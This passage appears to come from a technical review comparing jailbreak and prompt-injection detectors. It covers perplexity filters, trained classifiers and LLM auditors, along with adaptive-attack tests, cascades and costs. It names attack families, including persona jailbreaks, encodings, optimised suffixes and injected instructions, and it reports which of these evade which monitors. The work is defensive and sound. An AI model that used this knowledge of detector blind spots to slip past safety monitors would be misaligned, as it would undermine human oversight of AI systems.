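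The researchers used six methods to alter the titles of musical instruments on Amazon and of businesses on Yelp. Two of the methods add typing errors or punctuation, two replace words with similar ones, one appends words of praise, and one has ChatGPT rewrite the title. They kept only the altered titles that led the system to recommend the item to more users, and paired each with its original. They used 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

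The perplexity filter used Qwen3-8B, with a threshold that kept the FPR on benign titles below 1%. The trained classifier was RoBERTa, an encoder that the team fine-tuned on labelled titles. The general models worked under several conditions:

| Detector | Amazon: TPR | Amazon: FPR | Yelp: TPR | Yelp: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| RoBERTa | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
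| General model, instruction only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| General model with written rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| General model with random labelled examples | 69% | 5% | 54% | 2% |
| General model with similar labelled examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The perplexity filter was useless at this threshold, since it flagged altered titles about as rarely as the originals. Yang and colleagues held only this filter to an FPR of 1%, and a looser threshold might have caught more. But the filter was poorly suited to these texts anyway. A typical Amazon title is a string of product terms, sizes and abbreviations. A language model probably assigns a low probability to such a title even unaltered, so one more typing error makes little difference.

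The table allows a comparison at equal FPRs in two places. On Amazon, RoBERTa and the general model with written rules both flagged 8% of benign titles, but the general model caught 75% of attacks while RoBERTa caught 60%. On Yelp, RoBERTa and the general model with similar examples both had an FPR of 4% and caught practically the same share of attacks.

The general model missed most attacks on both sites when given only an instruction. This is unsurprising because nothing in these titles is harmful. A seller who calls a guitar "top-notch" may be manipulating a recommender or just advertising, and the label depends on where the text came from. Rules or examples showed the model what the researchers counted as an attack.

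GuardAgent, the researchers' own detector, is a hybrid of an auditor and a trained classifier. During training, a general model guesses which of two titles was altered. After every three mistakes, another model compares the failed cases and rewrites a list of rules. At test time, the detector receives the final rules and the three most similar labelled examples. Both the rules and the examples help. On Amazon, TPR fell from 88% to 79% without the rules and to 81% without the examples.

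Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on DrunkAgent, a held-out family of attacks, and it caught every one with negligible false positives. The published DrunkAgent example openly orders the model to ignore its instructions and contains long runs of exclamation marks. It is much more conspicuous than a synonym in a product title, which makes the result less impressive. GuardAgent had more difficulty with attacks that replace words.

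### One filter on 28 templates

Averages over an attack family can also mislead. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, report results separately for 28 handwritten jailbreak templates. They compare several detectors, including perplexity, GradSafe and their own method, FJD, but no guard model or LLM auditor.

FJD measures the protected model's confidence in the first token of its reply. Jailbreaks tend to lower that confidence, so FJD flags prompts that produce low values. To widen the gap between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, it adds a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt and divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. FJD is essentially a statistical filter, although the researchers used labelled data to choose the temperature.

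These are the AUROCs for some of the templates, with Llama-2-7B as the protected model:

| Template | Perplexity | GradSafe | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places) | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.982 |
| Vowels removed | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.926 |
| "Evil confidant" persona | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| "AIM" persona | 0.523 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| "Developer mode" persona | 0.429 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
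| Rules against refusing | 0.007 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| Several techniques combined | 0.003 | 0.633 | 0.977 |

Perplexity had an AUROC above 0.8 on 16 of the 28 templates, below 0.2 on eight, and in between on the other four. Its averages over the researchers' two groups of templates were 0.53 and 0.69, which suggest weak performance throughout, but very few templates had scores near those averages.

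Chen and colleagues attribute the AUROCs near zero to readable templates and to benign prompts with fairly high perplexity. The filter's AUROC depended far more on the attacker's choice of template than on the protected model. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and both sizes of Vicuna, the AUROC was at least 0.989 for ROT13 and at most 0.004 for the combined techniques.

FJD's performance was much more consistent across templates, but it depended on the protected model. Against GCG suffixes, FJD had an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-2-7B but only 0.725 on Vicuna-7B, where perplexity reached 0.986. Perplexity also did slightly better against AutoDAN on the larger Guanaco model. FJD is therefore not the best detector in every case, although the captions to the main results suggest it is.

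### Where the tests disagree

Published figures for the same detector can differ widely, and differences in the attacks tested are often enough to explain the gap. In BELLS-O, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 93% of the In-the-Wild jailbreaks but only about 18% of the team's own wrapped requests, at the same settings. Different attacks could also explain why Fomin's test of Prompt Guard 2 gave 48.5% and the Singapore test of Prompt Guard gave 16%. Wang and colleagues criticize this problem with narrow tests in their survey.

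PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections at an FPR of 0.3% in BELLS-O, but only 2.1% at an FPR of 1% in Liu's test on AgentDojo. Both FPRs are low, so the difference probably comes from the texts tested. PIGuard's scores separate attacks from harmless material much less well in tool outputs, which are unlike the short prompts in the public injection sets.

Tests of perplexity detectors can disagree because they use different benign texts. Chen and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.82 against AutoDAN, depending on the protected model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured AUROCs close to 0.5 on a set that included AutoDAN, because they had matched the perplexity of their benign prompts to that of the fluent attacks.

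The studies also disagree on how to instruct an auditor. In Singapore, a long policy beat a short check on every model. Waibl and colleagues compared three instructions on plain harmful requests and found no such pattern:

| Accuracy | One-line question | Longer policy | Policy with list of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
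| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Labels probably explain much of this. The Singapore policy specified how the operator classified borderline cases, whereas the BELLS-O requests were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so the model had less need of a policy. The choice of prompt still affects the rankings. BELLS-O uses the one-line question for every general model, which puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a ten-point disadvantage on this set. Its jailbreak results may be too low for the same reason.

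### Attack families by paradigm

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Measured" means at least one study tested that combination, "inferred" means the entry is an expectation based on how the detector works, and "unknown" means neither applies. Pairs of percentages are BELLS-O medians. The first is the share of attacks flagged, and the second is the share of harmless requests flagged in the same wrapper. The AUROCs for suffixes, rewrites, role-play and encodings come from Chen and colleagues.

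| Attack family | Statistical filter | Trained classifier | LLM auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffixes | Measured: perplexity AUROC 0.96–0.99 | Measured on fixed strings: 10% / 4% | Measured on fixed strings: 91% / 0% |
| Readable optimised text (AutoDAN) | Measured: perplexity AUROC 0.70–0.82 | Measured: GradSafe AUROC 0.74–0.92 | Inferred: often caught, because the request stays readable |
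| Fluent rewrites (PAIR) | Measured: perplexity AUROC 0.11–0.32 | Measured: 16–54% caught | Measured: 79–92% caught |
| Role-play and pressure | Measured: perplexity AUROC 0.43–0.84 on four personas | Measured: 71% / 70% | Measured: 86% / 17% |
| Encodings | Measured: perplexity AUROC from below 0.01 to above 0.99 | Measured: 55% / 43% | Measured: 91% / 2% |
| ASCII art | Unknown | Measured: 43% / 44% | Measured: 10% / 0.5% |
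| Low-resource languages | Inferred: flagged, along with harmless text in the same language | Measured: 17% / 8% | Measured: 80% / 0% |
| Requests among harmless questions | Inferred: missed, because no part is improbable | Measured: under 7% / up to 5% | Measured: about 90% / up to 1% |
| Injected instructions | Inferred: missed if fluent | Measured: 2–96% caught, depending on texts and threshold | Measured: 28–100% caught, depending on the question and the texts |
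| False claims in planted documents | Measured: perplexity AUROC 0.20–0.76 | Unknown | Measured: 1–3% caught |
| Reworded product listings | Measured: 1–2% caught | Measured: 60–64% caught | Measured: 17–79% caught |
| Attacks over several turns | Inferred: missed if each turn is ordinary | Unknown | Unknown for an auditor that reads the whole conversation |

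## Testing against attackers who know the detector

Almost every detection rate given so far comes from a fixed test set, whose attacks were collected before the detector was tested. Such a test measures how well the detector catches existing attacks. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and can adjust inputs to evade it, dropping those it catches and building on those that get through.

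An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed, even without learning from failures. If a detector has a TPR of 99% and misses the other 1% at random, the chance of getting at least one attack past it in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, who defeated most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

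### What an adaptive test has to state

A tester has to state what the attacker knows, how many queries the attacker may make, what feedback each query returns, and what counts as success. The attacker's knowledge can range from a general description of the detector to its full weights. An attacker who sees a numerical score, rather than only a verdict, can tell whether a change helped even when the detector still blocks the input.

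Attackers must get the same number of queries against each detector because some detectors respond much faster than others. In the Singapore test, Prompt Guard took 0.04 seconds per prompt and the auditor on GPT-5.1 took about 4 seconds. In an hour, an attacker could try about 90,000 inputs on Prompt Guard but only 900 on the auditor, which might then look more robust just because it is slow. A second test with equal time or money is also worth running, since delay and expense deter real attackers too.

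An attack should count as successful only if it both passes the detector and achieves its aim. A harmless sentence passes most detectors, and an attack altered to look harmless may no longer work on the model.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) study attackers who plant text in an email or calendar entry. An attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a particular function with the user's private data in it, which a program can check. The researchers developed each attack on one set of invented conversations, tested it on 500 others, and reported how many queries the search had needed. Each step of a search used 25 to 50 queries, so a budget given in steps can look much smaller than it is. They found that small adaptations defeated many defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

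Jailbreaks are harder to score. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition, so most tests use a language model to judge whether an output is harmful. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as this judge can get a near-perfect score, because both miss the same attacks.

The rules differ a lot between tests. The table compares the Gemini tests with three others. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tests a prompt-injection detector called CAD. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* includes adaptive tests of MTK. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for AI agents that browse the web.

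| Test | Attacker's knowledge | Budget | Feedback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Possibly the user's request, but not the private data | Number of queries reported for each attack | Model's output, sometimes with probabilities | Function call containing the private data |
| CAD | Neither the detector nor its threshold | 6 rounds of rewriting | Outcome of each attempt | Agent carries out the attacker's goal despite the filter |
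| MTK | Model and detector, in full | 1,000 steps per version of the attack | Model's internal values | Jailbreak works and the detector doesn't flag it |
| Web agents | How the defence works, but not its weights | 10 rounds per page | Defence's output or the agent's behaviour | Agent completes the harmful action before any alarm |

### An injection detector before and after retraining

CAD checks each sentence that an agent retrieves and deletes those that look like planted instructions. "Pay this by Friday" is normal in an invoice that the user asked about but suspicious in a hotel review, so CAD takes the context into account. It computes an embedding φ of the sentence sⱼ alone, then measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of the user's request q together with the whole document s:

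features of sⱼ = φ(sⱼ), joined to φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ)

A small neural network turns these features into a probability, and CAD deletes the sentence if the probability exceeds 0.5. These are some of the results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
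| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| PromptLocate | 60.5% | 43.8% | 21.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

PIGuard and CAD both stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD. On the banking tasks, attack success against PIGuard rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 56% with adaptive ones.

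The adaptive attacker in this test was fairly weak. An attacker who can adapt an attack can also reuse the fixed one, so a good adaptive attacker should never do worse than a fixed attack. The adaptive attacks did worse in three of the table's six rows, including the one for the agent with no defence. Six rounds of rewriting evidently didn't always produce an attack as good as the standard one, so a stronger attacker might well exceed 8.0% against CAD.

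CAD also had an advantage on AgentDojo because a language model had written its training data from examples in the same three groups of tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools and goals, attack success rose from 3.5% to 8.6%. When there was no attack, the defended agent completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent.

Moving CAD's threshold to 0.25 or 0.75 left adaptive attack success on AgentDojo between 7% and 8%. Liu and colleagues got larger changes from adversarial training, which means training a detector on attacks altered to resemble evasions. They had a language model reword the malicious sentences in the training data, then minimised a weighted loss:

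L = α × (loss on reworded attacks) + (1 − α) × (loss on original data)

| α | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: adaptive attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The paper calls the loss in performance from reaching 0% on AgentDojo modest, but the agent completed 16 percentage points fewer tasks, a drop of more than a quarter. On AgentDyn, the same setting made the agent almost useless, which also makes it hard to hijack. With a small α, task completion barely fell on AgentDojo but fell ten points on AgentDyn, so operators would have to choose α on their own tasks.

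Zhang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they retrained WARD-2B, a detector for web agents, on their own attack pages. For agents that also read a page's list of clickable elements, attack success fell from 87.0% to 0%, but the share of harmless pop-ups flagged rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. For agents that see only screenshots, the share flagged rose to 38.9%. The 87.0% was measured on the fixed attacks, so the 0% probably was too, and it is weak evidence of how the retrained detector would handle a new adaptive search.

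The same study shows why testers should also run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent. One detector raised no alarms on the fixed attacks, yet attack success rose from 89.3% to 95.6% after adaptation. Avoiding alarms can't explain that rise, so the new pages were probably more persuasive to the agent. Against another detector, SnapGuard, success rose from 15.9% to 80.6%, far too much for greater persuasiveness alone to explain.

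### MTK's adaptive results

MTK faced an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. The researchers adapted GCG to each of five detectors that read a model's internal values, with thresholds set for an FPR of 5%. These are the results on Llama-2:

| Detector | TPR, ordinary GCG | TPR, adaptive | Adaptive attacks that jailbreak the model | Jailbreak and pass (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
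| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 81% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 57% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 67% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 72% | 17% |

On Vicuna, MTK caught 85% of the adaptive attacks, and the estimate in the last column was 13%. All four rivals caught none there.

The last column is the right quantity, but the paper calculates it by multiplying two rates:

share that jailbreak and pass = (share that jailbreak) × (1 − TPR)

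This formula is correct only if passing the detector and jailbreaking the model are independent. Of every 100 adaptive attacks on Llama-2, 72 jailbroke the model and 24 passed MTK. The number that did both could be anything from 0 to 24, and the formula gives 17. Counting the attacks that did both would give the actual number.

The paper also reports an average TPR of 85% over 27 versions of the attack on Llama-2. This average overstates how well MTK would do against a real attacker, who would drop the six versions that never jailbroke the model and that MTK always caught. TPR alone can also understate a detector's performance. In one version, TPR fell to 29%, but only 21% of the attacks still jailbroke the model, so an estimated 15% both evaded MTK and succeeded. The highest such estimate for any version was 19%.

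These rates may come from very few attacks. The paper describes a test set with 500, but 17 of the 18 TPRs for two of the three attack objectives are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, which suggests that each covers about 21 attacks. If so, the 76% rate is 16 out of 21, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 89%.

The attack on MTK was also less direct than those on its rivals. MTK's score depends on rankings, which gradient-based search can't optimise, so the researchers had to optimise approximations of the score. Failing to evade a detector this way is limited evidence that it can't be evaded. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attack may break MTK's central assumption that jailbreaks move through the model's layers differently from benign prompts.

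An adaptive test should also report false positives, because a detector can resist attackers by flagging nearly everything. MTK flagged 2% of the harmless but malicious-looking prompts taken from a benchmark called OR-Bench. But 200 of the 800 benign prompts in MTK's reference set also came from OR-Bench, and the paper includes no version of MTK without them. The fairest comparison is with other detectors that also received OR-Bench examples. Given those examples, SmoothLLM also flagged 2% of the harmless prompts, but it caught 81% of ordinary GCG attacks, compared with MTK's 95%. SelfDefend, which uses a general model as a judge, caught 99% of the attacks but flagged 26% of the harmless prompts.

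### A theorem about images

Researchers who study image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. An attacker can change an image's pixels slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting such images is closely linked to labelling them correctly, although detection seems easier.

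In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Any such detector yields a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never rejects anything. Given an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, return it.
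2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whatever image x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to ε and has accepted x′, so its label for x′ must be correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but the method needs no extra training data. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a similarly slow detector robust up to ε.

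The theorem provides a way to check published claims. A detector's robust accuracy, the share of images on which it is robust, is at least

1 − [FPR + (1 − TPR) + error rate on unaltered images]

One detector was reported to have an FPR of 20%, a TPR of at least 81% and an error rate of 5% against attacks up to distance 4. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, and hence a classifier with the same accuracy up to distance 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Tramèr thought these claims were more likely to be wrong than to reflect an unnoticed breakthrough, since most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks and stronger attacks had since broken several of the detectors.

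The theorem doesn't carry over to jailbreaks and prompt injections, because text has no agreed distance that reflects meaning. The number of characters that differ between two texts obeys the triangle inequality, but it doesn't measure how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning by changing very few characters. A paraphrase can change most of the characters in a sentence without changing what it means.

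For images, a limit on distance roughly ensures that the altered picture still shows the same thing. Rando and colleagues note that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, since a harmful answer is a failure whatever text the attacker writes. If ε were unlimited for images, the region around a picture of a cat would include every picture of a dog, and a robust detector would have to reject all the dog pictures or label them cats. No useful detector could meet that condition, so the theorem would not apply to real detectors.

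Tramèr's reason for doubting the published claims still applies to text. A high TPR on fixed attacks doesn't show how well a detector will catch inputs designed to evade it, so a text detector tested only on fixed attacks lacks the same evidence that most of those 14 image detectors lacked.

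## Speed, cost and running detectors in stages

Detectors differ far more in speed and price than in accuracy. A linear classifier can check an input in 3.4 milliseconds, while the slowest Singapore auditor took 5.9 seconds, about 1,700 times as long. An operator who can't run a slow detector on every input can run it on only some, but needs a faster or cheaper method to select them.

### What one check costs

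The figures below come from four studies that used different machines and prompts, so only large differences between them are informative. Majhi and colleagues timed the two word-frequency classifiers, Alshaalan and Rodrigues timed Llama Guard, and Le and colleagues timed the Singapore auditors. The figures for Prompt Guard 2, Qwen3Guard and the general models come from Waibl and colleagues.

| Check | Time per input | Price per million inputs | Conditions |
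|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point statistic | Almost none | Almost none | Reuses the protected model's own computation |
| Linear classifier | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | Timed on a 32-core server, priced on a smaller rented machine |
| LightGBM | 49 ms | $2.77 | As above |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 30 ms | $20 | One H100 GPU, one input at a time |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 190 ms | $129 | As above |
| Llama Guard, first version | 550 ms | – | One H100 GPU |
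| General models answering 0 or 1 | 440–2,460 ms | $39–$1,257 | Commercial services, network time included |
| Singapore auditors | 1,440–5,880 ms | – | Hosted models that write out their reasoning |

The change-point statistic adds only a little arithmetic per token, because the protected model already computes next-token probabilities for the user's message. But anyone who relies on a closed commercial model would have to run and pay for a second model to get the statistic.

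Majhi's team calculated prices by multiplying running time by the hourly rent of a machine. This assumes that the rented machine is never idle and is as fast as the larger one they timed. The same calculation gives $0.19 per million checks at 3.4 milliseconds each, so the published $0.17 is slightly too low. Even if the true price were ten times higher, a million checks would cost about two dollars.

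The speed of a neural network depends heavily on hardware. Mamba, the small language model that the same team fine-tuned as a classifier, took 24 milliseconds on an A100 GPU and 1.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, took 418 milliseconds in their test but about 170 in BELLS-O, which used a newer GPU and possibly faster software.

An auditor's speed depends as much on its instructions as on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 0.68 seconds on plain requests when Waibl and colleagues asked it for a single digit, and 5.88 seconds in the Singapore test, where it had to write out its reasoning first. GPT-5 mini took 0.95 and 2.67 seconds, respectively. The extra text probably accounts for most of the difference.

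### Network time, batching and idle machines

In BELLS-O, Lakera Guard and PIGuard both averaged 0.21 seconds, but for different reasons. Lakera Guard is a commercial service, so its time includes network delay. PIGuard ran locally and took about 0.03 seconds on five of the six test sets, but 1.1 seconds on In-the-Wild, whose jailbreaks are long.

The median general model was 37 times slower than the median trained detector on the attack tests, but only about 5 times slower on plain requests and responses. The attack detectors are mostly tiny encoders, whereas many harmful-content detectors are guard models with billions of parameters. Network time also inflates both ratios, because all the general models ran as remote services and most trained detectors ran locally. Among remote services, trained detectors were still about 3 times faster than general models on content moderation.

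Batching can reverse a price comparison. Waibl and colleagues priced the local detectors on a GPU processing one input at a time, which leaves most of its capacity unused. Commercial prices already reflect the savings from serving many customers at once. Without batching, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version cost $0.129 per 1,000 plain requests, twice as much as the general model gpt-oss-120b at $0.064. In batches of 512, Qwen3Guard's cost fell to $0.004, about a fifteenth of the general model's.

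Across ten guard models, the median saving was 26-fold, with a range of 3-fold to 158-fold. Part of the saving comes from switching to a cheaper GPU. Batching also lowers the cost per input, but it doesn't speed up any single answer, because each input waits for its whole batch.

Small operators face the opposite problem because they spread the fixed cost of a GPU over few inputs. At the study's price of $2.39 an hour, an H100 costs about $1,720 for a 30-day month. If it checks only 100,000 inputs in that time, the cost is about $17 per 1,000, far above the price of any commercial model in the test.

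### Combining two verdicts

Suppose one detector has a TPR of a₁ and an FPR of b₁, and another has a₂ and b₂. If their errors are independent among attacks and among benign inputs, the combined rates are:

Flag if either fires: TPR = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), FPR = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

Flag only if both fire: TPR = a₁a₂, FPR = b₁b₂

Suppose two detectors each have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and their errors are independent. The "either" rule, which flags an input if at least one detector flags it, raises the TPR to 96% and the FPR to 9.75%. The "both" rule, which requires both detectors to flag it, lowers the rates to 64% and 0.25%.

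Real detectors tend to miss the same attacks, which shrinks the gain. Here each detector still misses 20 of 100 attacks, and only the overlap changes:

| Attacks missed by both | Caught by at least one | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shared misses) | 100 | 60 |
| 4 (independent) | 96 | 64 |
| 12 | 88 | 72 |
| 20 (identical misses) | 80 | 80 |

With 12 shared misses, a second detector adds 8 attacks instead of 16. With 20 it adds none, however good its own TPR looks.

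Two detectors' errors can be strongly correlated even when they share only a small fraction of them. Majhi and colleagues found that a linear classifier and Mamba shared only 23% of their errors on familiar data, and concluded that the two fail on disjoint inputs. But each was wrong on only about 4% of the 5,924 test prompts, so they would share about 10 errors if their errors were independent. If the 23% refers to all prompts that at least one of them got wrong, they shared about 90. The two detectors still complement each other, but much less than independent ones would.

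The "either" rule can raise both the TPR and the FPR, but lowering one detector's threshold can do the same. A fair comparison therefore holds the FPR fixed. However correlated the detectors are, their combined FPR can't exceed b₁ + b₂, so an operator who tolerates a 1% FPR can set each detector to 0.5% and check whether the pair has a higher TPR than the better detector alone at 1%. Pairs that use different evidence are the most likely to, such as windowed perplexity and the linear probe, which caught different attack families in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues.

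### What a cascade saves and what it loses

Running two detectors on everything costs c₁ + c₂ per input. In a cascade, the second detector sees only a share p of the inputs:

average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

This is cheaper than running the second detector alone only if c₁ is less than (1 − p) × c₂.

Suppose a first stage takes 3.4 milliseconds to either clear an input or pass it on, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%. The second stage is an auditor that takes 1.5 seconds and has a TPR of 90%. If attacks are rare, the share of inputs passed on, p, is about 20%, so the average time falls from 1.5 seconds to about 0.3 seconds. The inputs passed on, including one in five harmless ones, still take the full 1.5 seconds.

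The cascade flags an input only if both stages do (the "both" rule), so its TPR can't exceed that of either stage. The first stage clears 5 of every 100 attacks, and the auditor can't recover them. The overall TPR is between 85% and 90%, depending on how many of those 5 the auditor would have missed anyway. A good first stage therefore needs a very high TPR, but its FPR can be mediocre because false positives at that stage only add to the expense.

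A first stage that blocks some inputs and passes all the rest to the second stage doesn't cause any additional missed attacks. But it saves little, because nearly all the harmless traffic still reaches the second stage. If the first stage can both block and clear inputs, as in GuardChain below, the second stage can't correct its false positives or its missed attacks.

### A gate in front of Llama Guard

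Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their change-point detector to decide which prompts Llama Guard should read. Their test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks with optimised suffixes. Windowed perplexity served as a rival gate:

| | Llama Guard, first version | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, guard reads everything | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| F1, change-point gate | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Calls saved, change-point gate | 42.2% | 33.8% |
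| Calls saved, best windowed gate | 18.2% | 13.5% |

With the first version, skipping 42% of guard calls cuts the average guard time from 0.55 to about 0.32 seconds per prompt. The gate is a poor detector. The guard still ran on about 10,000 prompts, so the gate must have passed along at least 56% of the benign ones. It was still useful because benign prompts make up 96% of the traffic, so clearing even 44% of them avoids many guard calls.

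These savings depend on rounding, because the researchers took the highest saving at which F1, rounded to two decimals, was still at its best. At the threshold with the highest unrounded F1, the gate saved only 22.3% and 16.7% of calls, the figures given in the abstract. The researchers also chose both thresholds using results on the test stream itself. By design, the benign prompts had higher perplexity than the attacks, which put the windowed gate at a disadvantage.

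The choice of attacks matters more. Every attack in the stream had an optimised suffix, which is the kind of text this gate was built to detect. The paper notes that plain requests, harmful or not, have about the same entropy as the system prompt, so the gate would tend to clear them. But Fomin's test showed that Llama Guard detects plain harmful requests best. On traffic that contains such requests, the gate could let through many that Llama Guard would have caught, and the F1 measured here would not reflect those misses.

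### GuardChain

Majhi and colleagues built a cascade called GuardChain from three of their detectors. A pattern filter first checks for known injection phrases. LightGBM then scores the prompts the filter doesn't settle, and its verdict is final for scores below 0.35 or above 0.65. Mamba runs only on the prompts that score in between.

| F1 | LightGBM alone | Filter and LightGBM | All three stages | Mamba alone | Share reaching Mamba |
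|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0.968 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.960 | 1.9% |
| Obfuscated text | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.927 | 3.8% |
| Held-out sources | 0.412 | 0.435 | 0.573 | 0.981 | 20.3% |

On familiar data, the full pipeline did worse than LightGBM or Mamba alone. The pattern filter is the most likely cause. It classified 18% of those prompts, and F1 had already fallen to 0.909 before Mamba was added. On obfuscated text, where the filter classified under 5% of prompts, the drop was tiny. The published scores imply roughly 400 extra errors on familiar data, so if the filter made them all, about 40% of its 1,051 decisions were wrong. Mamba couldn't correct these errors because prompts classified by the filter never reached it.

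On the held-out sources, Mamba raised the pipeline's TPR from 28% to 40%. Most of the attacks that still got through never reached it, because LightGBM had cleared them with confidence. Adding the guard model Granite Guardian as a fourth stage caught one more. Narrowing the band of uncertain scores to between 0.45 and 0.55 lowered F1 to 0.478, while on the other two tests the change made almost no difference. (Mamba's own 0.981 is inflated, because almost all of those texts are attacks.)

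The cost formula also shows that GuardChain saves less than its paper reports. The paper gives a cost of $3.58 per million prompts on the held-out sources, against $6.80 for Mamba alone. That figure omits the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts that are then passed to Mamba. Including it raises the total to $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80, or about $4.15, a saving of 39% instead of 47%. An operator who rents a GPU full-time to handle a fifth of the traffic would save nothing, because the GPU costs the same when idle.

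The pipeline was slower than Mamba alone, averaging between 33 and 43 milliseconds on the three tests compared with Mamba's 24, because LightGBM is slower on a CPU than Mamba is on a GPU. Starting with the 3.4-millisecond linear classifier would solve the speed problem, but its F1 on the held-out sources was only 0.012 higher than LightGBM's.

### Mixing auditors

Le and colleagues tested whether several auditors together beat one. The auditors run in parallel, and the system flags a prompt if the weighted average of their scores exceeds a threshold:

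w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … > τ, with weights that add up to 1

The team searched for the weights and threshold with the best F1 on four-fifths of the 929 prompts, tested them on the remaining fifth, and rotated through all five parts. They compared each group of auditors with the best smaller group drawn from the same models:

| Auditors in the group | Groups tried | Groups that improved | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
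| One | 5 | – | 0.880 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| Three | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| Four | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

Adding GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the largest gain in F1, 0.024. With only 159 attacks, catching one more raises F1 by about 0.004, so that gain is equivalent to catching roughly six more attacks. The best trio's lead over the best pair is equivalent to catching about one more.

The researchers attribute the losses to conflicting signals, but overfitting seems at least as likely. Their search was fine enough to include weights that in effect ignore an added auditor, so a larger group could always match the smaller one on the prompts used for tuning. If the larger group then does worse on new prompts, the search has probably fitted chance patterns in a small sample.

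Running the auditors in parallel limits the delay to that of the slowest one, but the operator pays for all of them. The best trio includes Claude Haiku 4.5, so it would take about 6 seconds per prompt, compared with 4 for GPT-5.1 alone. Le's team recommends the pair of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini for labelling data offline, where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter.

### Matching the arrangement to the product

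A cheap classifier on its own suits a product with heavy, stable traffic where a single bad answer does little damage. The operator has to keep training it on that traffic and check for attacks it misses. One way to check is to send a random 1% of the inputs it clears to an auditor. At the BELLS-O price for GPT-5.2, about $1.05 per 1,000 inputs audited, this adds roughly $10 per million inputs. If one in 1,000 cleared inputs were an attack, the sample from a million would contain about ten attacks.

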